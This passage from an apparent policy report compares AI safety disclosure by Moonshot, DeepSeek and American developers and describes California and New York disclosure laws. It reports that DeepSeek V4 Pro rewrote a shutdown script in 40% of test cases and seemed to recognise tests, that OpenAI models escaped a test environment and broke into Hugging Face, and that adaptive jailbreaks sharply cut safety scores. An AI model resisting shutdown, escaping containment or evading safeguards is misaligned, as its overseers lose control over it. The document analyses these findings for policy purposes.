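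The most important limit of the comparison is that the institutes turned off the American models' system-level protections to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with the protections on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. The table therefore compares help that anyone could get from K3 with help that almost no one could get from the American models. In July 2026, an attacker might have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refused.

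The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could explain why K3 was so much weaker at cyberattack than at general coding. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive cyber help, so a developer training on Claude's outputs would get few examples of cyberattack. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyberattack. The Decoder also reported, in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, that K3 was well behind in mathematics, which Anthropic's cyber filters can't explain.

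### What the open weights added

The institutes published their results four days before the weights came out, so they did not need the weights for the first version of the assessment. They could presumably have tested a closed Chinese model the same way, as long as it was sold to the public. Once the weights were out, testers no longer had to rely on Moonshot's service.

Irregular, a security company, ran K3 on its own systems. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests of increasing difficulty. K3 did well on the easiest set, which consists of self-contained technical problems. The second set, CyScenarioBench, consists of attacks with many stages, and K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete one of its challenges. GLM-5.2 had often managed the opening stage but never finished a challenge. On the hardest set, open-ended research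 into real software, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

These results also help estimate how far Chinese models lag. Every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. K3 did so about half a year later. That fits an earlier UK AISI estimate, reported by The Decoder, that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

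A developer that publishes a system card but keeps its weights closed gives outsiders a very different kind of information from one that does the reverse:

| What an outsider might want to know | Kimi K3: open weights and a technical report | Claude Mythos Preview: closed weights and a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a dangerous ability the developer did not test for | Can run a test | Needs access from Anthropic |
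| What it does without the company's filters | Can host it without them | Depends on Anthropic and the testers it admits |
| How the company built it | Design, training stages and working code, but not the data | Almost nothing |
| What went wrong inside the company | Little or nothing | Several incidents in detail |
| Why the company thought its decision was safe | Little or nothing | A long argument, with its doubts |

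Open weights are more useful than a short system card would be for finding out how dangerous a Chinese model is, because Americans can test the model themselves instead of trusting the developer's claims. A system card is still better for judging the company that made the model, so the weights don't replace it.

Although K3's weights are open, few universities or small testing groups can run the model themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Most of these groups will have to rent access from a company that hosts the model.

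### Methods that came back

Competitors can also study the weights and the report to learn how Moonshot works, including how K3 handles long texts. Most language models compare each new word with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as a text grows. In about three-quarters of its layers, K3 uses a technique called Kimi Delta Attention, which needs less computation. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, in which older material fades.

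For speed, the software processes tokens in blocks of 16 and divides by the total amount of fading within a block. If the fading is strong, the result can be too large for the chip's quick, low-precision arithmetic. In an earlier model, Moonshot avoided this by doing part of the calculation a slower way. Diogenes explains K3's solution, which an engineer at an American company could copy in an afternoon. K3 never lets the logarithm of the fading at each token go below −5. Over 16 tokens the total can reach −80 at worst, so the largest number the chip has to handle is e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. That fits in the number format, which goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A limit of −6 would have been too loose.

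Moonshot says K3's design and training together make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, Kimi K2. If that is right and the gain carries over to other companies' models, the methods could be very valuable to developers with far more computing power than Moonshot. Moonshot also released six engineering projects under permissive licences, including the sandbox system in which it trained K3 to act as an agent.

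Other researchers soon used this material. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) read K3's structure from its configuration file and found that its layers are arranged as in a Moonshot model 58 times smaller. In September, *Complex KDA* (2026) analysed and extended Kimi Delta Attention. German, Swiss and EU bodies funded that work, which used European public supercomputers.

Moonshot's openness has limits. NVIDIA lists the training data as undisclosed. According to Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This requirement restricts American cloud companies that want to sell the model, but American engineers can still learn from the report.

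Moonshot also used information that an American developer had published. In its launch post, it said that for BrowseComp, a test of web research, it used a method of condensing earlier text taken from "the Claude model cards". K3 scored 90.4% without this method, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 91.2% with it. Critics of system cards can fairly cite this as proof that Chinese developers read them and use them. But what Moonshot gained is tiny compared with the methods it published a few days later.

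Moonshot may have learned more from the joint assessment. It could not measure the full ability of the American models itself because their safeguards kept interrupting. On one set of long coding tasks, Claude Fable 5 passed work to a weaker model 35% of the time. The two governments published an average for American models with the safeguards off, which gave Moonshot information about their level of ability that it could not have bought. They left out the models' names, which makes the figure less useful as a target.

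### Dangers other than cyberattack

The joint assessment covered only cyber ability, and government tests of earlier Kimi models were not much broader. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, both models scored 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5% and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 49.5%.

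CAISI also measured political censorship. In Chinese, K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. This matters to anyone who relies on the model for news or history, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help with a weapon. CAISI did not test for biological or chemical dangers.

Independent researchers filled part of that gap for the next major version, K2.5. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong et al., 2026) found that the model's dual-use knowledge, which is useful for both legitimate science and weapons, was similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was competitive at cyberattacks but below the frontier, much as K3 was later.

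The finding about knowledge is probably more worrying than the one about refusals. Anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing, so a better refusal rate would mostly have hindered people who used K2.5 through Moonshot's own service. The model's knowledge stays in the weights, so a developer that wants to reduce this danger in an open model has to limit that knowledge before release.

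K3 also had a small independent audit. On 10 August, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reported tests of misalignment, honesty, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and dual-use knowledge. Agarwal tested Moonshot's hosted version with reasoning and a content filter on, and the official weights on another company's servers with both off. An audit of this kind depends on open weights. The two versions are difficult to compare because a difference in their results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host.

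### When outside testing fails

Outside tests usually come late. CAISI published its results for K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. The K3 assessment took only seven days and appeared before the weights, but Agarwal's broader audit came two weeks after them. By then nobody could have recalled K3. On 27 July, Willison found seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models.

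Outsiders also can't test a model that its developer is still using privately. Moonshot said in its launch post that an early version of K3 had done most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Leading American companies treat a model's ability to do this kind of AI research and development as a danger to test for. Outsiders didn't know K3 was doing this work until Moonshot disclosed it, and they still don't know what precautions the company took.

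A larger risk is that Chinese developers stop releasing weights. Xi Jinping praised open-source AI the day after K3's launch, but The Wire China reported that limits on open weights might now be necessary from Beijing's point of view, and regulators were already discussing limits on foreign access. If Moonshot withheld the weights of its next model but still sold access abroad, UK AISI and CAISI could repeat something like their July assessment, but Irregular and Agarwal could not repeat theirs, and American engineers would lose access to the methods. If Moonshot sold the model only in China, foreign testers might be unable to test it at all.

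Americans get the weights because openness currently suits Moonshot's business and Beijing's policy. Either could change within months, so it would be unwise for American policymakers to treat open weights as a permanent substitute for published safety results. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, a habit of publishing safety results would be more useful, because a company can keep publishing results without releasing its weights, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

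Moonshot shows signs of making a habit of publishing safety results. On 24 October it announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the announcement unusually frank about how Moonshot had measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Moonshot had published its first cyber results 11 days after K3's launch, but it published K3.1 Pro's on the day of the announcement.

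It is hard to know why. Moonshot may have been responding to the joint assessment, to American examples, to Chinese regulators or to the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could confirm its numbers until then. Even if the cut is real, it applies only to the new model, and anyone who wants the older abilities can still use K3.

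### An assessment within 72 hours

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) proposes that the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Daniel Remler is a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments. Each came out weeks or months after the model's release, and some time after officials had finished the technical analysis. Part of the delay therefore came after testing, and the government could remove that part without hiring anyone.

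Remler also recommends classified testing by the Energy Department, cyber alerts about Chinese models, monthly meetings with allies and testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. He mainly argues that officials should ask what a Chinese model can do, not how far it trails the American ones. K3 supports his argument, because the same assessment that placed it "significantly below" the American frontier found that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself.

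Three days is very little time for a proper evaluation. The joint assessment took seven days and still covered only one danger, with a few tests. Expert probing of the kind Anthropic arranged for Claude Opus 4.7 is hard to do in three days. A 72-hour report would therefore contain mostly automated tests, and would probably be weakest on biological and chemical dangers, where expert judgement matters most. It would work better as a first warning, followed by a fuller report some weeks later.

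An assessment within 72 hours would work best for releases like Moonshot's, where sales start before the weights are published. For both K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot planned to start sales 11 days before the deadline for publishing the weights. The assessment would have appeared at least eight days before that deadline, early enough for companies to prepare for more capable attackers and for officials to raise concerns with Moonshot. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, people will already have copied the model by the time the assessment appears.

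Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) agrees that governments need a greater capacity to evaluate models but objects to focusing on which country a model comes from. In the week of the K3 assessment, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. A rule that applied only to Chinese releases would have missed this, and so would any test that began on release day, because OpenAI was still evaluating the models internally.

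## DeepSeek's move from no safety results to a published risk policy

Moonshot has been publishing cyber results for only a few months, while DeepSeek's record goes back two years. For most of that time, DeepSeek published almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. Then, in little more than a week at the end of 2026, an outside tester released a safety assessment that DeepSeek had paid for, and DeepSeek released its own safety framework. DeepSeek is a good place to look for norm diffusion in the Chinese industry because it is the best known of the companies that critics of one-sided disclosure complain about.

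### Early commitments and the R1 paper

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about how they manage safety. The commitments resembled those that 16 companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May, which also included a promise to publish frameworks with danger thresholds. The Chinese commitments did not require companies to publish thresholds or test results.

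DeepSeek released R1 the following month. It described the training in detail but gave no safety results for cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. Signing the commitments evidently made little difference to what it published.

The first real change came when referees at *Nature* objected that DeepSeek's R1 paper contained too little about safety. For example, DeepSeek had not estimated how easily someone could build an unsafe model on top of R1. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation, which appeared with the paper in September 2025, eight months after it released the model for download.

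In that evaluation, Guo and colleagues compared R1 with models such as GPT-4o on public and in-house safety tests, in many languages and under jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They rated R1's safety without DeepSeek's filters as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with the filters on. They also warned that people could retrain an open model to weaken its protections. Tests like these mainly measure how often a model gives harmful answers, so they can't replace dangerous-capability evaluations.

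DeepSeek disclosed more safety results in response to the referees than it had after the 2024 commitments, probably because a journal can refuse to publish a paper. But it released its later models, including V4 Pro in April 2026, without a comparable evaluation, and in July the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade for risk assessment.

| Date | Event | What outsiders learned about dangers |
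|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek signs the Chinese commitments | Nothing about any model |
| January 2025 | R1 released | Nothing |
| September 2025 | R1 paper in *Nature* | How often R1 gives harmful answers |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro released | Nothing comparable |
| Late November 2026 | Concordia AI's assessment of the August version of V4 Pro | Results in five areas of danger |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek's risk policy | How it will decide on future releases |

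### The institutes that tested Chinese models

While DeepSeek published little, two Chinese organisations were developing the kind of testing that American system cards describe. One was Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. The other was Beijing-based Concordia AI, which advises companies and officials on AI safety and runs a public platform that monitors the risks of advanced models. In 2025 they jointly published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.

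The framework analyzes each danger by where the model operates, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. For instance, skill at finding software flaws is more dangerous in a model that can reach live networks and that criminals can obtain. For each danger, it sets a red line that a model must not cross and a yellow line that serves as an early warning.

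Shanghai AI Lab then applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and foreign models. It found that none had crossed a red line, and none had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattack or runaway AI research. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The lab was less sure about biological and chemical risks.

According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. Among the models that worried them, they singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 from spring 2025. They gave this warning more than a year before DeepSeek published a policy on the danger.

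These institutes matter to how norms spread because they made a foreign practice domestic, so a Chinese company can adopt it without citing an American competitor.

### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence about the dangers of any DeepSeek model. (Chinese reports date it to 25 November, and Concordia's English page is dated 26 November.) DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review the findings and could not veto them.

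Concordia compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the August version less capable than both the best closed and the best open model in every area of danger.

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
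| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to spot than its predecessor, and avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often, though still less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long |

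The results for the model's protections were worse. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, filters that run on the company's servers, raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the two sets of figures are on the same scale, the guardrails made up for most of the loss in biology but less than half in the area where they helped least.

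In loss-of-control tests without guardrails, V4 Pro in 40% of the relevant cases rewrote a script meant to shut it down. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. The 40% figure applies to anyone who downloads the weights, because they get the model without the guardrails. But the model often seemed to recognise well-known tests of this kind, and Concordia advised caution about the results. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or may respond as if the test were a game.

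Concordia tested the model through an API, an interface that lets software send it requests, so the results show how the model behaves as DeepSeek built it, but not after someone has retrained it. Concordia also has a commercial interest in further commissions, and it helped write the framework that DeepSeek later adopted. The terms of the contract reduce the concern about bias, and the findings are unflattering. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported to French readers that the model's protections were fragile and that the results raised questions for companies that run such models on their own computers. DeepSeek paid for the report that led to this coverage, which suggests that it wanted more than an advertisement.

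### The policy of 3 December

About a week later, DeepSeek put a 12-page "Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" on its website. The fullest account of it is Cheng 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx. DeepSeek reaffirmed that it would keep releasing open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders examine a model and let users keep their data on their own machines. It also set conditions for releasing the weights of its strongest models.

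The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last area is broad. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao 赵, 2026) explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and that it includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's independent work on building better AI. American companies usually treat such AI research as a separate danger.

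In each area, DeepSeek's testers must answer three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek asks the second question because a model able to deceive people is different from one that is also inclined to, according to Liu 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The difference matters less for an open model, because users can retrain it.

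DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers in each area, by comparing it with other companies' models:

| Tier | Ability in the area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict protections, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
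| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

A model gets a separate rating in each of four areas, whatever its overall ranking. A model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at biology could be L1 in three areas and L3 in the fourth. That L3 rating would block the release of its weights unless DeepSeek could show a safety margin.

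The red-line analysis uses version 2.0 of the framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia. Guancha 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the framework contains five red lines for the four areas, presumably because biological and chemical weapons have one each. For every danger, DeepSeek's assessors also record how severe and how likely the harm would be, how uncertain they are and why, how much the model would add to existing risk, and how much it would add in combination with other models.

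ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that a model cleared for DeepSeek's website and API will need separate approval before its weights are released. DeepSeek will turn off its server-side guardrails when it tests any model it plans to release as open weights. Given Concordia's findings, this is probably the most useful part of the policy, because it brings the tests closer to the conditions in which many people will use the model. A full test would also involve trying to retrain the model.

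If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix Tech 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the new ethics committee will have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release, but the committee includes staff from teams with an interest in releasing it. Liu doubts that companies will keep to voluntary safety rules that conflict with commercial interests, and a committee made up of employees does little to remove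 that doubt.

### A yardstick that moves

The main restriction, on L3 models, will rarely apply while DeepSeek trails the American companies. L2 is more likely to matter, though V4 Pro is still well below that tier. If Concordia's findings are right, the August version would be L1 in all four areas. DeepSeek could then have released the model's weights after an ordinary assessment, even though it resisted being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases and lost most of its caution under attack. The tiers depend on how capable a model is compared with others, so a badly protected model can still be in the lowest tier.

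The dividing line between L1 and L2 also moves whenever another company releases a strong open model. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, the test of turning browser flaws into attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Suppose DeepSeek had judged cyber ability by this test alone and GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open model before K3. A DeepSeek model that scored 28% would have been L2 in mid-July and L1 by the end of the month, after Moonshot released K3's weights, even though it would have been no less dangerous to a poorly defended company.

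A sensible argument for this arrangement is that anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download the stronger model, so withholding a weaker one prevents little harm. The argument is less convincing if the weaker model is cheaper to run or easier to jailbreak, or if many similar models together make an attack easier. DeepSeek's assessors are supposed to consider the combined effect, but an L1 model needs no red-line analysis.

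The arrangement also makes DeepSeek's caution depend on its least careful strong competitor. If Moonshot, Alibaba or an American company releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek may release anything weaker under its ordinary procedure. Under the thresholds in American frameworks, which mostly describe what a model could help someone do, a competitor's release would not automatically change a model's rating. (Several American companies have, however, given themselves room to relax their protections if a competitor goes ahead without them.)

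### American results as a possible yardstick

To rate a model L3, DeepSeek has to know how capable the leading closed models are in each area of danger. Zhao describes these as the world's leading models with controlled access. Most of them are American, so published American safety results could help DeepSeek decide which models to rate L3. Neither Zhao nor the other reporters who covered the document say that DeepSeek will take its figures from system cards.

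DeepSeek could try to test the closed models itself, but their safeguards would probably interrupt its cyber tests, as they interrupted Moonshot's. Concordia tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so some comparison is possible. For abilities that the safeguards prevent outsiders from measuring, a system card or a government assessment would be a better source.

Accurate American results might lead DeepSeek to release weights that it would otherwise have held back. For example, a closed model might complete 76% of a set of cyber tasks with its safeguards off, but only 60% for an ordinary customer because the safeguards block some of them. If DeepSeek's own model scored 65%, DeepSeek would rate it L3 after testing the closed model as a customer, but L2 if it relied on the published 76%. The L2 rating would make it easier to release the weights.

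That is a possible drawback of one-sided disclosure that its critics have overlooked, and it has little to do with the AI race. If an American company published only a broad conclusion, such as "High" for biology, it would give DeepSeek less help in deciding what counts as dangerous, but it would also give everyone else less information. The problem arises because DeepSeek judges danger by comparison. If it used a fixed threshold, the American score would not affect its rating.

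### What DeepSeek promised to publish

DeepSeek said it would publish a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. According to Cheng, these will describe the model's architecture, size, intended uses, known limits and training data. They will also state that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, list the areas of danger covered, summarize the test results, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing the model. The summary will include results from outside testers.

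This is a substantial promise from a company that published no such statement with R1 or V4 Pro. If DeepSeek keeps it, the claim that Chinese rivals publish nothing comparable will weaken. But a summary can be very short, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full results or methods. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the complete analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, and that it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Outsiders could therefore learn that a margin exists without being able to check its size.

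Another gap is that the approvals cover open weights and online services, but not models that DeepSeek uses only internally. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, which suggests that some dangers begin before release. DeepSeek did say that it would protect its systems against theft and unauthorised access throughout a model's life.

DeepSeek also counts publishing model cards as a safety measure for open weights, along with licence terms that cover the dangers in the policy. The licence terms are hard to reconcile with its usual practice. In an earlier description of how its models work, DeepSeek said it released all its weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. It would need to add separate terms, which would be difficult to enforce against someone running the model privately. The new policy also attaches conditions to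 DeepSeek's earlier, unconditional commitment to release all weights, although TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the company remains committed to openness.

On 4 December, Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and relied on copies that readers had saved. Guancha gave no explanation for the disappearance, and other outlets kept describing the policy as current. DeepSeek may have taken the document down to correct it, or because it disliked the speculation that it was abandoning open source. It is harder to hold the company to what it wrote without an official copy online, and treating the policy as settled practice would be premature until DeepSeek restores the document or releases a model under it.

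### Four explanations

Supporters of American disclosure might credit the American example for the policy. Several of its features come from practices that American companies started, including published frameworks, tests for dangerous capabilities and a safety statement with each model. Chinese journalists also discussed it in the context of American practices. Liu mentioned it alongside OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November until January.

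The timing counts against a direct response to those announcements. Concordia tested five models in five areas and published the results a week after OpenAI's post of 18 November, so it must have started well before that post. Any American influence on DeepSeek was probably slower and less direct, and its most visible route is the Shanghai and Concordia framework.

European law explains the wording better. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice asks developers to assess four such dangers, and DeepSeek's four areas are nearly the same, but the code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek is less likely to have based its list on Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, because neither has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. The code also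 provides for developers to publish summaries of their frameworks, and DeepSeek called its document a "summary".

DeepSeek may have picked up some of this European vocabulary through Concordia's work rather than directly from the EU. Concordia also used "systemic risk" in the title of its assessment, and in 2026 the European AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. But if DeepSeek wrote the policy so that it could legally serve European customers, the policy would be evidence of legal compliance rather than of safety norms spreading.

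Domestic pressure best explains DeepSeek's committee. China's 2023 research ethics rules call for review committees of at least seven members with a chair, and DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and almost the same name. The company has also timed disclosures to Chinese rules before. It published the description of how its models work on the day in September 2025 when China's requirements for labelling AI-generated content took effect.

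Other Chinese developers also began to disclose more. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, issued an evaluation note for GLM-5.3 in the second half of 2026, and Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. A shared cause seems likely because these changes came within a few months of DeepSeek's. The cause could be pressure from officials or the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, which gave any company with downloadable weights a reason to worry about blame.

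DeepSeek may also have had commercial reasons. A published assessment makes it easier to sell to banks, governments and foreign companies. In November, Yicai reported on a very large fundraising round with 31 prospective investors, who might prefer a company that can show how it controls its risks. If DeepSeek ever catches up with the closed American models, the policy would also give it a respectable reason to keep its best model behind a paid API. But if DeepSeek had only wanted an excuse, it probably wouldn't have needed to pay for Concordia's tests or publish separate rules for four areas.

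These explanations are compatible, and different parts of the policy probably have different origins. The evidence is strongest for the influence of European wording, a Chinese committee and red lines from Chinese institutes. All of these draw on a practice that American companies began, so the norm does seem to have spread in a loose sense. It is much harder to argue that DeepSeek would have published less in December 2026 if Anthropic and OpenAI had published shorter system cards that year.

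### Distrust of American warnings

Anthropic's example may not carry much weight in China because of attitudes to the company there. Anthropic has stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, called for tighter chip controls and accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and wrote that one of his main reasons was its description of China as an adversarial nation. If someone who worked at Anthropic feels this way, engineers at DeepSeek are unlikely to follow its example.

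Chinese media also question the motives behind American safety warnings. On 25 November, Yicai, part of a state-owned media group in Shanghai, asked in a headline whether the claim that a model was "too strong to release" was a warning or marketing. Leikeji had already called American safety reports a form of advertising. Readers who accept this view have no reason to think a Chinese company should publish similar reports, except perhaps for publicity.

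American safety ideas have still spread in China despite distrust of the companies promoting them. Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek's policy covers several of the dangers that American companies warn about, including models that deceive people or resist being shut down. DeepSeek based its red lines on work by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, so it did not have to endorse a company that has accused it of misconduct. Distrust may be one reason domestic institutes are so important in spreading these practices.

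It also limits what further disclosure by American developers could achieve. An extra 50 pages in Anthropic's next system card would probably influence DeepSeek less than a new Concordia test based on those pages. American developers that want Chinese companies to test more carefully could publish their test methods in a form that institutes like Concordia can reuse, which would do little to weaken their own competitive position.

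### Evidence that would separate the explanations

DeepSeek's next few releases should make it easier to tell the explanations apart, because each one predicts different behaviour.

| Main influence | What DeepSeek would probably do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| American example | Use tests and thresholds from American cards, and add detail when American companies do | American cards get longer and DeepSeek's stay the same |
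| EU law | Follow the EU's categories and change its documents when EU guidance changes | Equally full results for models that it does not offer in Europe |
| Chinese officials | Disclose more at about the same time as its Chinese competitors, soon after official guidance | DeepSeek goes well beyond what its competitors publish |
| Commercial interest | Publish favourable results and keep weights closed when that is profitable | It publishes damaging results, or delays a profitable online service because of them |

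Some of this evidence would be ambiguous, because the EU's categories overlap with American ones and officials in Beijing often give guidance privately before they publish it. Internal documents or interviews with the policy's authors would be more informative, particularly if they showed which foreign frameworks the authors had read.

An L2 model would be the most useful test of the policy, because DeepSeek would have to carry out a red-line analysis, get the committee's approval and explain its decision in a model card. A card with scores for each area, from tests run without guardrails, would be comparable to part of an American system card. If DeepSeek reported only that the model had passed, the card would contain little more than the bare claims of safety testing that SemiAnalysis excluded from its count.

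## Disclosure laws in California and the EU, and an unpublished White House framework

DeepSeek can still decide how much to include in its promised model cards. The largest American developers have less freedom. Since 1 January 2026, California has required them to publish some safety results with each new frontier model. But the law requires little, and most of a long system card is still voluntary. The federal government has meanwhile become more secretive, and in August it decided not to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models.

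### What California requires

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) would be the broadest law of its kind in the United States. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

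A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish a safety framework. By the time it releases the model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers fewer dangers than most American cards do. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Helping a human hacker who directs each step doesn't seem to fit the definition, so some of the cyber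 results in the Mythos Preview card probably went beyond what the law requires.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymous, aggregated information about the incidents.

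Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

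These two rules bring American disclosure closer to the conditions under which Grossman and Milgrom expected silence to be revealing, but they don't help with tests a company never ran.

Critics of one-sided disclosure could get much of what they want without repealing SB 53. A company could replace a 245-page card with a short summary and redact anything that would help a competitor. But the law requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a company that promised more detail there would first have to change the framework, then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

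Anthropic would have had much less choice about whether to publish anything on Mythos Preview. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos to find flaws in their software, so giving them access probably counted as deployment even though the public couldn't buy the model. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself, it would have had to send the state a confidential summary, but it would not have had to publish anything about that particular model. This gives developers worried about informing rivals a reason to keep their best models internal for longer, which would leave the public knowing least about those models.

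### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version legislators passed that June would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The amended law drops the ban and cuts the fines, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

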